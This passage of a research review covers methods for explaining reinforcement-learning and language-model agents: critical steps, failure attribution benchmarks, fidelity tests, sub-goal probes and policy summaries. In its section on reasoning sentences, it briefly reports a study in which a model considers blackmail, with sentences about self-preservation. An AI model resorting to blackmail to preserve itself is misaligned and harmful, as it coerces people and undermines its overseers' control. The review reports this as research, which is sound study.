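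The curves can also help decide when to restart an agent. In 30 of the runs, there was a step at which starting afresh looked clearly better than continuing. When the researchers restarted the agent with the number of steps it had left, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued.

### Asking a language model to choose the steps

Reading a record is far cheaper than rerunning it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, had GPT-4o read successful runs by expert agents and select at most 30% of the steps as critical. The instructions described four kinds:

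- plan creation, where the agent breaks the task into sub-goals
- critical observation, where it identifies key information
- critical action, where it makes significant progress towards the goal
- self-correction, where it reconsiders an earlier decision.

They then trained a smaller language model to imitate only the selected steps, although it could still read the rest of each run. The table shows the model's average scores on ten kinds of task from its training and four new kinds.

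| Steps used for training | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30% selected by GPT-4o | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30% chosen at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% that GPT-4o had not selected | 56.2 | 29.9 |

On familiar tasks, GPT-4o's selection was clearly better than a random one. On new tasks it was hardly better, so most of the improvement over training on all steps seems to come from using fewer steps. But training only on the steps GPT-4o did not select was much worse in both cases, so the selected steps contain something the agent needs to learn.

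That doesn't show that these steps decided the outcome. A step can be a good lesson because the smaller model would have got it wrong, even if the expert would have succeeded without it. Chen and colleagues tried to check this by starting the smaller model just after each critical step. Its score rose from 54.8 to 76.4 in a grid world called BabyAI and from 18 to 44 in a maze. But starting partway through an expert's successful run should help at any step, and they didn't compare these results with starts after other steps.

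They also compared the steps GPT-4o chose with steps selected by rerunning the agent. Training on either set gave almost the same results in the two environments they tested, but this doesn't show that the sets contained the same steps. With only five reruns per action, the estimated values were often 0 early in the run and 1 later, so the rerun method selected few steps. They left out environments that create a new goal at every reset, where reruns are impossible.

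### How often the chosen step is right

Most work on finding the decisive step in a record concerns failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Annotators read each record to find the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They didn't rerun anything, and they were unsure about some of the labels. The best of three ways of asking a language model to find the step was right 14.2% of the time, and accuracy fell as the records got longer.

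Results on this dataset have improved since. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace information backwards from the final error and mark where mistakes entered, spread or were corrected. They separately look for loops in which the agents make no progress. This produces up to four candidates, and a language model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. The method found the labelled step in 50.0% of runs from automatically designed teams and 32.8% of runs from a hand-designed team, where random guessing would score 19.1% and 4.2%. Newer models also do fairly well without such a procedure. In *CatchBench* (2026), eight of eleven models scored between 33% and 45% on 126 Who&When runs, which averaged only about nine steps.

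Mistakes are harder to locate in longer runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs by coding, computer-use and science agents. The best of six models found it in 26.8% of the failed coding runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs, while the best score on the much shorter science runs was 63.2%. The models were often close. GPT-5.5 picked the exact step in 21.9% of coding runs but was within three steps in 48.7%. Rahman and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on such labels, and it located mistakes better than the large models did, so training can remove part of the difficulty.

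Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures. *Who&When Pro* replays the first part of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only runs whose outcome changes from success to failure. This gave 12,326 runs with a known faulty step. The labels are still imperfect, because the agent makes fresh random choices when it continues and could sometimes have failed without the inserted error.

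Inserted errors can also be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step without reading the others. It found every inserted error in one group of 311 runs and 95% in another of 3,276. Three general-purpose models found only 56% to 59% of the errors in the first group. After training on the labels, two smaller models reached almost 100%, but they had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the general-purpose models lost at most nine.

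These scores all measure agreement with a label. Shen, Tang and colleagues instead compared the answers of four models with the measured changes in an agent's chance of success. Only 7 of 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop. The chance of success did not fall at about two thirds of the labelled steps they tested directly. Restarting the agent at the steps the models chose lowered its expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the two newest models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

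| Runs | What counted as the right step | Accuracy of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first results (2025) | Experts' judgement | 14.2% at best |
| Who&When, Liao and colleagues | Experts' judgement | 32.8% and 50.0% |
| Coding runs, Rahman and colleagues | First mistake marked by people | 7.2–26.8% |
| Computer-use runs, Rahman and colleagues | First mistake marked by people | 22.7–32.3% |
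| One group in *Who&When Pro* | Inserted error | 56.3–58.8% |
| Coding runs, Shen, Tang and colleagues | Largest measured drop | 3.7% |

The last row is so low partly because the models were told to look for mistakes, which don't always coincide with the largest drop in the chance of success. Their instructions came from Rahman and colleagues, who define a mistake as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and exclude passive reading of the environment. But in 81% of the runs, the largest drop came at a step where the agent only read something. A sensible search that turns up a misleading file can lower the chance of success without being a mistake. An agent can also make a mistake that it usually repairs, which would hardly lower its chance. The researchers also tested ten steps that a human annotator had labelled using the same instructions, and the chance of success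 didn't fall at five of them.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the key step differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, this step could come very late in a coding run, since an agent could in principle undo a wrong edit as long as it had enough steps left. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of failed runs had no clear turning point, which fits the gradual losses in 30 of the 47 measured runs.

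*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished record can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. It cites an earlier study in which failures to check the work were also common in successful runs. This seems right about proof, but a reader can still suggest where to look. So far, these suggestions have saved little work. When Shen, Tang and colleagues simulated a search that tested one model's answer first, it used 255 continuations instead of 276 and was no more accurate. *ReplayRCA* (2026) suggests the more practical standard of crediting a diagnosis if acting on it rescues the run in a replay, whether or not it names the earliest cause.

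### Which sentences of the reasoning matter

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and researchers can apply the same resampling within that reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a model's reasoning on mathematics problems just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue many times. They compared the final answers with those from continuations that kept the sentence. Because the new sentence often restates the original, they counted only continuations in which it differed in meaning.

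Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than sentences in which it calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The key step was a sentence in which it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the right answer, 19. The arithmetic that followed was necessary, but the model would usually do it correctly once it had chosen that approach.

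An idea can also return after its sentence is removed. If the model doesn't propose the conversion in one sentence, it may do so in the next, which makes the first sentence appear unimportant. This is the same problem as with the two keys that each open the door. In a follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the later reasoning too. In scenarios where a model considers blackmail, they found that its sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it went ahead, so a motive that stands out to a reader may have little to do with the decision.

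### Whether a written plan gives the agent's sub-goals

An agent that writes "first find the failing test, then correct the function" seems to have listed its own sub-goals. Chen and colleagues more or less accept this in their selection method, where they describe plan creation as the point at which the agent formulates sub-goals. GPT-4o also writes its own list of sub-goals for each run before choosing the critical steps. This second list is GPT-4o's interpretation of the run, and it could be sensible even if the agent never planned that way.

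The agent's own plan is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the plan stays in the text the model reads before each later action and can influence those actions. But the agent doesn't have to follow it. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) uses a list of nine ways agents fail at computer tasks, including issuing commands that contradict their stated analysis and drifting to another goal.

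An observer can use the plan to set a starting probability for the agent's sub-goal, then revise it as the agent acts. Suppose an agent follows its written plans nine times in ten, and this plan says it will fetch the key before going to the door. The odds are then 9 to 1 that it is heading for the key. In the earlier example of inferring sub-goals from actions, each move towards the door and away from the key was eight times as likely if the agent was heading for the door as if it was heading for the key. After one such move, the odds are 9 to 8 that it is heading for the key, and after two they are 64 to 9 that it is heading for the door. The plan is useful as a starting point, but it shouldn't outweigh a consistent series of actions.

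A more direct check is to resample the plan and see whether the later actions change with it. Writing a different plan into the record is less reliable. In *Thought Branches*, hand-written changes to the reasoning had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model produced itself, possibly because the model processes text differently when it would not have written that text itself.

A written plan can also mislead about timing, because the agent may have committed to it earlier. In the four coding runs that Shen, Tang and colleagues read closely, the agent's chance of success usually fell when it first adopted a wrong idea, often during a routine search, and the agent stated the idea in full only later. An agent may also have sub-goals without writing a plan, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible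 reasoning.

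## Testing whether key steps and sub-goals are true to the agent

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the agent. *Fidelity* is how well an explanation matches what drives the agent's behaviour or its return. Calling a step key is a claim about the return, so the usual tests interfere with the agent at that step and measure how its results change. Naming a sub-goal is a claim about where the agent is heading, so testing it requires different experiments. Researchers developed most of those experiments for other purposes, such as studying how agents plan.

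### The fidelity score

Guo and colleagues introduced the usual test for key steps in 2021, together with EDGE, which learns to predict the return from recorded episodes. Swapping a few actions in the recording wouldn't work, because different actions would have led to different states afterwards. The test therefore reruns the episode:

1. Take the K steps with the highest importance scores and find the longest unbroken run among them.
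2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Act at random until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the episode, and compare the new return with the recorded one.

If the run covers l of the episode's T steps, and the return changes by d out of a largest possible change d_max, then

score = log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max).

A low score means that a short run had a large effect, so low is good.

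Suppose the agent won a 200-step game of Pong, and a method's 20 top-ranked steps include an unbroken run of 10. Over several reruns, random actions during that run change the return by an average of 40% of the largest possible change. The score is then

log(0.05) − log(0.40) = −3.00 + 0.92 = −2.08.

The example averages over reruns because a single rerun of a win-or-lose game changes the return either completely or not at all, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

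Cheng and colleagues use the same test for StateMask, which learns where an agent can act at random without affecting its return. They reversed the sign of the score, so higher is better in their paper, and they explain in the supplement that this makes the results easier to present. The Pong run would score +2.08 in their version, and both versions rank methods the same way.

The score depends only on the ratio between the two shares. A run of 10 steps that changes the return by 40% gets the same score as a single step that changes it by 4%. A developer looking for the cause of a defeat would probably care much more about the 10-step run.

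### How the methods compared

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong and on two games between simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend is a penalty shoot-out. They compared EDGE with other methods that predict the return from recordings. RUDDER credits each step with the change in the prediction, while saliency methods measure how strongly the prediction responds to small changes at each step. The other two methods, an attention network and Rationale Net, learn which steps to focus on. EDGE had the best fidelity score in all three games for every K they tried. It was also best in most settings on two simpler tasks, CartPole and Pendulum.

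In their supplement, Guo and colleagues also ranked steps by the agent's own state value V, but this ranking did poorly. They suggest this was because the learned values contained errors and because V measures the return expected from a state, not how much the state contributed to the result.

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and two value-based scores in ten games. They explained 500 episodes of each agent, repeated the experiment three times, and set K to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps. StateMask had the best score in every game and setting. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in the card game DouDizhu and in StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. StateMask also scored best in four games with weaker agents, most of them taken from halfway through training.

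The value-based scores were the lazy gap, which subtracts the average Q from the best Q, and Value-max, which ranks states by V. Cheng and colleagues attribute Value-max to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both of those papers rank states by gaps between Q values. Value-max is a weak baseline because Cheng and colleagues took the absolute value of its scores. In games where a win earns 1 and a loss −1, it therefore favours states where the result is almost settled and the agent's actions are likely to matter least. Its poor results are weak evidence against action gaps. The lazy gap is a fairer test of them, although in at least four of the games the agents had no Q function and Cheng and colleagues had to approximate one.

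### Weaknesses of the test

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE with its shared weights, which amount to a fixed list of step numbers, so its good scores don't show that it can find what was special about one episode. Cheng and colleagues also describe EDGE as a global method, so they probably compared the same kind of fixed list with methods that score each episode separately. That could explain part of StateMask's lead.

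The test also favours methods whose top steps lie next to each other, because it scores only the longest run of consecutive top steps. For example, one method might pick 20 consecutive steps of a 200-step game, where random actions lower the chance of winning by 0.40. Its score is log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39. Another method might pick four separate runs of five steps, one for each time the ball reaches the agent's paddle. Random actions in one of these runs lower the chance of winning by only 0.04, because the agent can usually recover, so this method scores log(0.025/0.04) = −0.47. This is the worse score, even if random actions in all four runs together would almost certainly lose the game. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing several runs in future.

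StateMask has a different kind of advantage, because its training, like the test, replaces actions with random ones and measures the return. This is legitimate, since sensitivity to random actions is a reasonable definition of importance and the mask still has to generalise to the test episodes. But EDGE learns only from recordings, without testing random actions. StateMask's better result is good evidence that it measures what it was designed to measure. It is an open question whether it would also do better if the test used the agent's next-best action or an action redrawn from its policy.

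The test also compares each rerun with the recorded return, so luck affects the score. On the slippery floor of the key-and-door task, a random action lowers the chance of success by only 0.025, but the test would give an average change of 0.425, and the crossing would appear important. The error should be smaller in games where the agent and the environment are almost deterministic.

Neither comparison used randomly chosen steps as a baseline. This would have been useful because random disturbances alone caused much of the damage when Liu and colleagues disturbed agents playing Pong.

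Papers use "fidelity" in several senses, so their scores can be hard to compare. Maliha and Hougen use it to mean how similarly different agents behave when they share critical states. In a highway task with several agents, StateMask scored 0.78 on this measure, the lowest of five methods, while EDGE scored 0.80 and Value-max 0.87. These scores don't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, which measure an effect on the return rather than agreement between agents.

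*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps predict the agent's behavior. A language model reads the explanation and predicts what the agent will do in a new state. The agents play Crafter, an open-world survival game, and have different priorities, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights with monsters. A correct list of key steps could easily fail this test, because knowing that picking up the key decided the result doesn't show which way the agent will turn in an unfamiliar room.

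### Repairing the agent at its key steps

Making the agent act at random at a method's key steps also tends to lower its win rate in new games. A more demanding test is whether developers can use the key steps to improve the agent.

Guo and colleagues did this with a table of corrections. They replayed each lost game ten times, with random actions at the five most important consecutive steps. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they stored the states and actions from those steps in the table. The repaired agent looked up its current state, took the stored action if there was one, and otherwise followed its usual policy. Over 500 games, this raised the win rate by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend.

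EDGE clearly outperformed the other methods only in You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Kick-And-Defend, Rationale Net matched EDGE's gain of 1.21 points. In Pong, RUDDER gained 1.89 points, and with only three runs of each experiment, the difference from EDGE was not statistically significant.

The results also depended heavily on the number of replays. With 20 replays per lost game, the gain in Pong was 4.84 points for EDGE and 4.48 for RUDDER. With 30, the gains fell to 0.80 for EDGE and 3.28 for RUDDER. Guo and colleagues explain that a larger table corrects more mistakes but introduces new ones, because the same state can occur in games the agent would have won. The result of a repair test therefore depends on the repair method as well as the explanation.

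Cheng and colleagues tried the table method on both humanoid games. In Kick-And-Defend, it produced no improvement with any of the four explanation methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the gain was 0 with EDGE's steps and at most 0.75 points with any method's steps. The agents came from the same public collection that Guo and colleagues used, so these results cast some doubt on how reliably the original gains can be reproduced.

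Cheng and colleagues preferred to retrain the agent. They replayed each episode to the start of its most important run of steps, then let the agent continue learning from there until the game ended. They left out three games where the agents were already close to optimal. StateMask's steps gave the largest gain in every remaining game, raising win rates by between 0.47 points in DouDizhu and 2.47 in noughts and crosses.

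Gains this small are hard to interpret. For an agent that wins half its games, chance alone would typically shift the win rate by about two percentage points between sets of 500 games. The reported variation between runs is often only about 0.1 points, which suggests the runs shared many of the same starting conditions. If so, the gains may be real for those games but differ on a new set.

The weaker agents had much more room to improve. The table gives the gains in percentage points when Cheng and colleagues retrained agents from the steps each method chose.

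| Game and agent | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, fully trained | 1.13 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.87 |
| Pong, half-trained | 5.80 | 5.40 | 12.00 | 13.60 |
| Kick-And-Defend, standard kicker | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Kick-And-Defend, weakest kicker | 7.42 | 8.43 | 4.78 | 10.26 |
| Connect 4, fully trained | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| Connect 4, half-trained | 24.80 | 35.80 | 36.20 | 37.60 |
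| Breakthrough, half-trained | 68.40 | 65.80 | 68.80 | 69.00 |

In Breakthrough, the agent improved by almost the same amount whichever method chose the steps. A half-trained agent will improve with nearly any further training, so most of the 69 points probably came from the extra training itself. The choice of steps mattered more in Pong, where retraining from StateMask's steps gained more than twice as much as retraining from EDGE's. Retraining from random steps would have shown how much of each gain came from the explanation.

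Cheng and colleagues added that control in RICE and found that key steps clearly beat random ones in some tasks but not in others. They also found that retraining only from critical states, as they had done with StateMask, easily causes overfitting, so an agent can fail to improve even when the explanation is right.

Correct key steps can also be useless for repair if the agent already acts well at those steps. A large gain is therefore reasonable evidence that a method found mistakes, but a small gain is weak evidence against the method.

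### Moving the supposed sub-goal

A test of sub-goals must distinguish the agent's real destinations from places it merely passes through. The simplest test is to move the supposed sub-goal and see whether the agent follows it.

Suppose an explanation gives the agent's sub-goal as reaching the key, which was in the upper left corner. The agent would take the same path if it had only learned to go to that corner. To distinguish the two, a tester can move the key to the lower right and run the agent again. If each move towards the key is eight times as likely for an agent heading for the key as for one heading for the corner, three such moves in a row raise even odds to 512 to 1 in favour of the key.

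The tester should also move something irrelevant, such as a lamp. If the agent changes course just as often when the lamp moves, it may be reacting to any unfamiliar layout. The tester can also give the agent the key at the start. If the agent normally gets the key in order to open the door, it should now go straight to the door, but if it has learned a fixed route, it may still walk to the corner.

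A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the key was always in the corner during training, the agent may never have had to learn what a key looks like, so it will keep going to the corner when the key is moved. "The corner" is then the better description of its sub-goal. But the agent may also wander aimlessly because nothing in its training resembled the new layout, which is little evidence of what it was doing in the original episode. New layouts should therefore differ from the training layouts only as much as the training layouts differed from each other.

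Some sub-goals, such as the arrangement of paddle and ball that Luss and colleagues found in Pong, can't be moved. A tester would instead have to change something the sub-goal supposedly depends on, such as the opponent's play.

### Measuring what a sub-goal contributes

An agent can head for a place that doesn't improve its chances of success. To find out whether reaching a sub-goal helps, a tester can compare episodes in which the agent has reached the sub-goal with episodes in which the agent can't reach it.

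Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, give a formula for this comparison. Their example is a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and is rewarded only for the pickaxe. Let A be the sub-goals under test, and B any other sub-goals that the tester wants to keep out of reach. The expected causal effect of A is

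ECE(A, B) = E[X | do(A = 1), do(B = 0)] − E[X | do(A = 0), do(B = 0)],

where X is 1 if the agent has achieved its final goal a set number of steps later and 0 if it hasn't. The notation do(A = 1) means that someone makes A true, whatever the agent would have done, and do(A = 0) means that someone prevents it.

Recorded episodes can't replace the intervention, because agents that reach the key may also be better at everything else.

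The choice of B can change the answer completely. In the earlier two-key example, the agent normally collects both keys and succeeds 60% of the time, but this falls to 10% if it can't open the door properly. The table shows the effect of having one of the keys.

| Door | Agent free to fetch the other key | Other key withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Either key opens it | 0 | 0.50 |
| It needs both keys | 0.50 | 0 |

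Withholding the other key reveals the tested key's effect if either key opens the door, but hides it if the door needs both. Khorasani and colleagues call a sub-goal "OR" if any one of its requirements is enough and "AND" if it needs them all. Running the comparison with and without the other key shows which case applies.

The formula was designed to decide which sub-goals a learning agent should explore next, so it needs some changes before it can test an explanation. During exploration, the agent acts at random after reaching a sub-goal. To explain a particular agent, the tester would let it continue with its own policy instead. The fixed number of steps must also be large enough for the sub-goal to affect the outcome. If the door is ten steps away, having the key has no effect on success within two steps.

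The definition works better for having an item than for being in a place, because Khorasani and colleagues assume that a sub-goal stays achieved once the agent has reached it. This is true of having a tool but not of standing in a doorway. Putting the key in the agent's inventory also saves it the walk to the key, which alone could raise its chance of success under a time limit. Starting the agent where the key was, with the key in its inventory and the steps usually needed to get it already counted, would avoid this.

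A large causal effect still doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the sub-goal. Crossing the slippery floor without slipping raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.90, whether or not anything in the policy is directed at avoiding a slip. Moving the sub-goal tests whether it guides behaviour, and the causal effect measures how much it helps. An explanation needs both tests if it claims that the sub-goal guided the agent and helped it succeed.

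### Looking for sub-goals inside the network

Researchers with access to the agent's network can also look for the sub-goal inside it. They usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the current sub-goal, from the numbers the network computes at one step.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a network to predict the next moves of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The squares and walls were in new places in every episode, and the training data didn't include the agents' sub-goals. Probes in the early layers predicted the sub-goal correctly about 30% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible sub-goals. Probes roughly in the middle of the six-layer network were right about 50% of the time.

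At the start of a stretch there is often nothing to show where an agent is going, which may explain why accuracy was only 50%. The probes gave the right sub-goal a higher probability as the stretch went on, as one would expect if the network was inferring the sub-goal from the moves so far. But the network was imitating other agents, so these results concern its estimate of another agent's sub-goal. They don't show that an agent trained by reward would represent its own sub-goal in the same way.

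A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers change the internal numbers and see whether behaviour changes too. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, using a second network that learned to steer the first by adjusting its middle layers. They collected the adjustments that were active when the robot reached a blue square, then applied them in other layouts, 30 steps into an episode. The robot reached the blue square 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the adjustments. When they steered it towards two squares in an order that never occurred in its training, success rose from 10% to 24%.

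The effects are modest, since the robot still missed the blue square in nearly two thirds of cases. But the same adjustment worked from different positions, which shows that it encodes something like "go to blue" and not just a fixed series of movements.

The steering network could be useful for dividing episodes into stretches. It learned to keep one adjustment for many steps and then switch, and in the episodes that Kobayashi and colleagues show, the switches matched the true changes of sub-goal almost perfectly. It learned this without labels, but it had access to the whole episode, as anyone explaining a finished run would. When the researchers trained both networks together instead of keeping the first one fixed, the steering network usually switched only once, at the beginning, which would poorly explain a task with several sub-goals.

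The best evidence from an agent that learned from reward comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game and no separate planning program. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either happened. The correct answers were known only after the episode ended.

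The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board, which suggests that they were reading the solution from the network rather than computing it themselves. With only 160 parameters each, they also had little capacity to solve puzzles.

Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the paths changed while the agent was still deciding what to do. It might start with a short route for a box and switch to a longer one after finding the first blocked, or send a box to a different target. The plans often had small flaws, such as a missing step. By altering the parts of the network that held the plan, Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan they had chosen. This makes it much harder to argue that the plan was only a by-product of the agent's decisions.

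Running such probes at each step of a recorded game could check an inferred list of sub-goals against the agent's plan. If the list shows the agent switching from one target to another at step 20, the predicted path of the box should change at about that point. If the path changes much earlier, the agent's actions revealed the switch only after a delay.

However, Sokoban is an unusually favourable case. The agent's network has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They still had to decide in advance what to look for. A probe for "heading for the key" can fail because the agent has no such sub-goal, because the network stores it in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or because the agent divides the task in a way that nobody tested.

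## One episode compared with a summary of the whole policy

An explanation can describe one run accurately but still be a poor guide to what the agent will do in the next. Policy summaries are meant to address this by describing the agent's behaviour across many situations. Some show clips from many runs, while others replace the policy with simple rules or describe it in words.

### Choosing clips from many runs

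HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir, builds its summary while the agent plays. At every step, it calculates the gap between the best and worst action values, which it uses to rank states. Once the summary is full, a new state gets in only if its gap is larger than the smallest one in the summary, and its clip replaces the clip with that smallest gap. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the agent played 50 games of Pacman, and the summary had room for five clips of 40 states each. Each clip shows about 30 states before the chosen one and 10 after it, so that viewers can follow what is happening. After adding a clip, the algorithm ignores the next 50 states to prevent overlaps.

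If step 100 enters the summary with a gap of 0.30, this pause keeps out step 120 even if its gap is 0.50, and the clip ends before reaching it. Over 50 games this hardly matters, since a similar state will probably come up again. In a single episode, the more important step would be lost, so anyone explaining one episode should score all its steps before choosing any.

Ranking the states of one run by the score gives a list of key steps, and ranking the states of 50 runs together gives a policy summary. But the summary can be repetitive. In a longer version of the key-and-door task, where the slippery floor is far from the key, the gap would be 0.50 at the key in every run and at most 0.10 anywhere else. All five clips in the summary would show the agent picking up the key. The agent slips in half of its runs, but no clip would show a slip, because the gap at the slippery floor is only 0.05.

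A second version of the algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, reduces the repetition. It finds the state in the summary that most resembles the new one, and the new state can replace only that clip. A second key pickup could then replace the first one, but not a clip of the door. The drawback is that the algorithm can exclude an important state because the summary has a similar one, yet keep a trivial clip. Suppose the summary contains an escape from a ghost with a gap of 0.50 and an uneventful walk with a gap of 0.05. The algorithm would exclude another escape with a gap of 0.40, although it matters much more than the walk.

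Amir and Amir asked people to choose a Pacman agent to play on their behalf. People chose the better agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips or the agent's first few clips. A version of HIGHLIGHTS with more diverse clips improved their choices further.

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) also select states by how often the agent visits them and how certain it is about what to do there. In their user study, clips of only good or only bad moments gave people wrong expectations of the agent, while a mixture of frequently and rarely visited states gave them a better idea of its general ability.

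In Sequeira and Gervasio's study, short sequences that showed the agent overcoming a difficulty and reaching its goal conveyed its strategy accurately. This is encouraging for explanations that follow a run, but the researchers derived the sequences from statistics on the agent's whole history, so viewers were not seeing an explanation of one particular episode.

### Rules and written summaries

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, fits a decision tree to the policy. A decision tree maps each state to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. For the key-and-door agent, the first test might be whether the agent has the key, and the second whether it is next to the door. The tree gives an action for every state, including those that no clip shows. But a small tree may not match the policy closely, and a large one is hard to read.

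Even accurate rules can make it hard to see where the agent is going, because they group states by action. Luss and colleagues applied VIPER to Four Rooms, the grid where the agent walks through doors to reach a goal. The groups did not match the rooms. In one room, squares where the agent moves up separated two groups of squares where it moves right. The rules gave the correct moves, but a reader would have to combine many rules to notice that the agent was heading for a door.

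In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model writes the summary instead. The agent plays 50 episodes in a grid world, and a program with fixed rules turns each observation and action into words. GPT-4 Turbo then describes the patterns it finds in this record. One agent could see only a small area around itself. According to the summary of its behavior, it moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, keeping to the right-hand wall.

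The model's summaries varied, so Admoni and colleagues generated ten for each agent and compared their meanings numerically. They chose the summary fifth closest to the average. The closest ones tended to be too general, and the most distant ones focused on details of particular situations.

To check the language model's summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. On the same scale, the students confirmed about 82% of the model's points. One summary included the claim that the agent frequently checked for walls, which none of the three students who judged it could confirm.

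These are good results for fairly simple agents, but they measure agreement with what experts could tell from about two minutes of video. Neither the experts nor the language model tested what caused the agent's behaviour. The language model also has to guess anything left out by the program that turns observations into words.

### A failure in 2% of runs

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of its runs. The chance that five randomly chosen runs include at least one failure is

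1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10.

The chance rises to 64% with 50 runs and to 95% with about 150. Even if one of the 50 runs behind a HIGHLIGHTS summary ends in failure, a state from that run must still rank above almost every other state to get one of the five places.

If the summary does include the failure, viewers may overestimate how often it happens. One clip out of five looks like a 20% failure rate, ten times the true rate. HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips for their importance, so the share of clips that show a failure doesn't measure how often the agent fails.

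An explanation of the failed run is limited in a different way because it doesn't show how often the agent makes the same mistake. It might show that the agent left the key behind and that picking it up would have raised the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.60. But the explanation would be the same whether the agent leaves the key behind in 2% of its runs or 60%.

Once the explanation has identified the problem as a missing key, developers can search other recorded runs for the same mistake to find out how common it is. If it affects 2% of runs, it will typically appear between 4 and 16 times in 500 runs. A mistake that affects 10% would appear about 50 times, so the two rates would be easy to tell apart.

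### Errors that the agent's own values do not show

If the agent's action values are wrong, both a summary of its policy and a list of key steps for one episode can leave out even a frequent mistake. People who watch a summary may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing, but someone investigating a failed run already knows that something went wrong. If the action gaps don't reveal the mistake, the investigator can replace actions in a simulator and measure the effect.

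An agent with poor vision would have a similar problem. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, trained several agents to play Frogger, where a frog must cross a busy road and then a river. One agent had a reduced ability to perceive oncoming cars. If an agent can't perceive a car, its network processes the moment before a collision as if the road were empty. The action gap would probably be small at that moment, even though a viewer would consider it the most important one in the game.

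Written summaries don't depend on action values, but they can still leave out failures. In Admoni and colleagues' tests, one agent unlocked the door in 93% of episodes. At that rate, the language model's record of 50 episodes had about a 97% chance of containing at least one failure. The researchers' list of the summary's main points describes the agent as efficient, with near-maximum rewards, and mentions no failures, though the full summary may have. A developer who needs to know the failure rate should count failures directly rather than rely on the language model to report them.

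### How well people could identify an agent's aims

Luss and colleagues compared SSX, which finds sub-goals in the policy's likely paths, with VIPER. The explanations described two Minipacman agents, one rewarded for eating food and the other for catching the ghost. Each participant answered ten questions with SSX explanations and ten with VIPER explanations. They judged whether the agent's aim was to eat or to hunt, or answered that it was unclear.

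To make VIPER's rules easier to understand, the researchers added pictures of the board showing the possible positions of Pacman, the ghost and the pill for each rule. They received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and removed five that were probably duplicates.

The remaining 32 participants gave significantly more correct answers with SSX (p = 0.01). They marked less than 5% of the SSX explanations as unclear, and more than 25% of the VIPER ones. These results are good evidence that sub-goals can convey an agent's aim better than rules for its actions. However, the question was about the policy in general, and the explanations did not describe how a particular game had ended.

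The study also doesn't show whether SSX works better than clips. Luss and colleagues left out methods such as HIGHLIGHTS because those methods require Q values.

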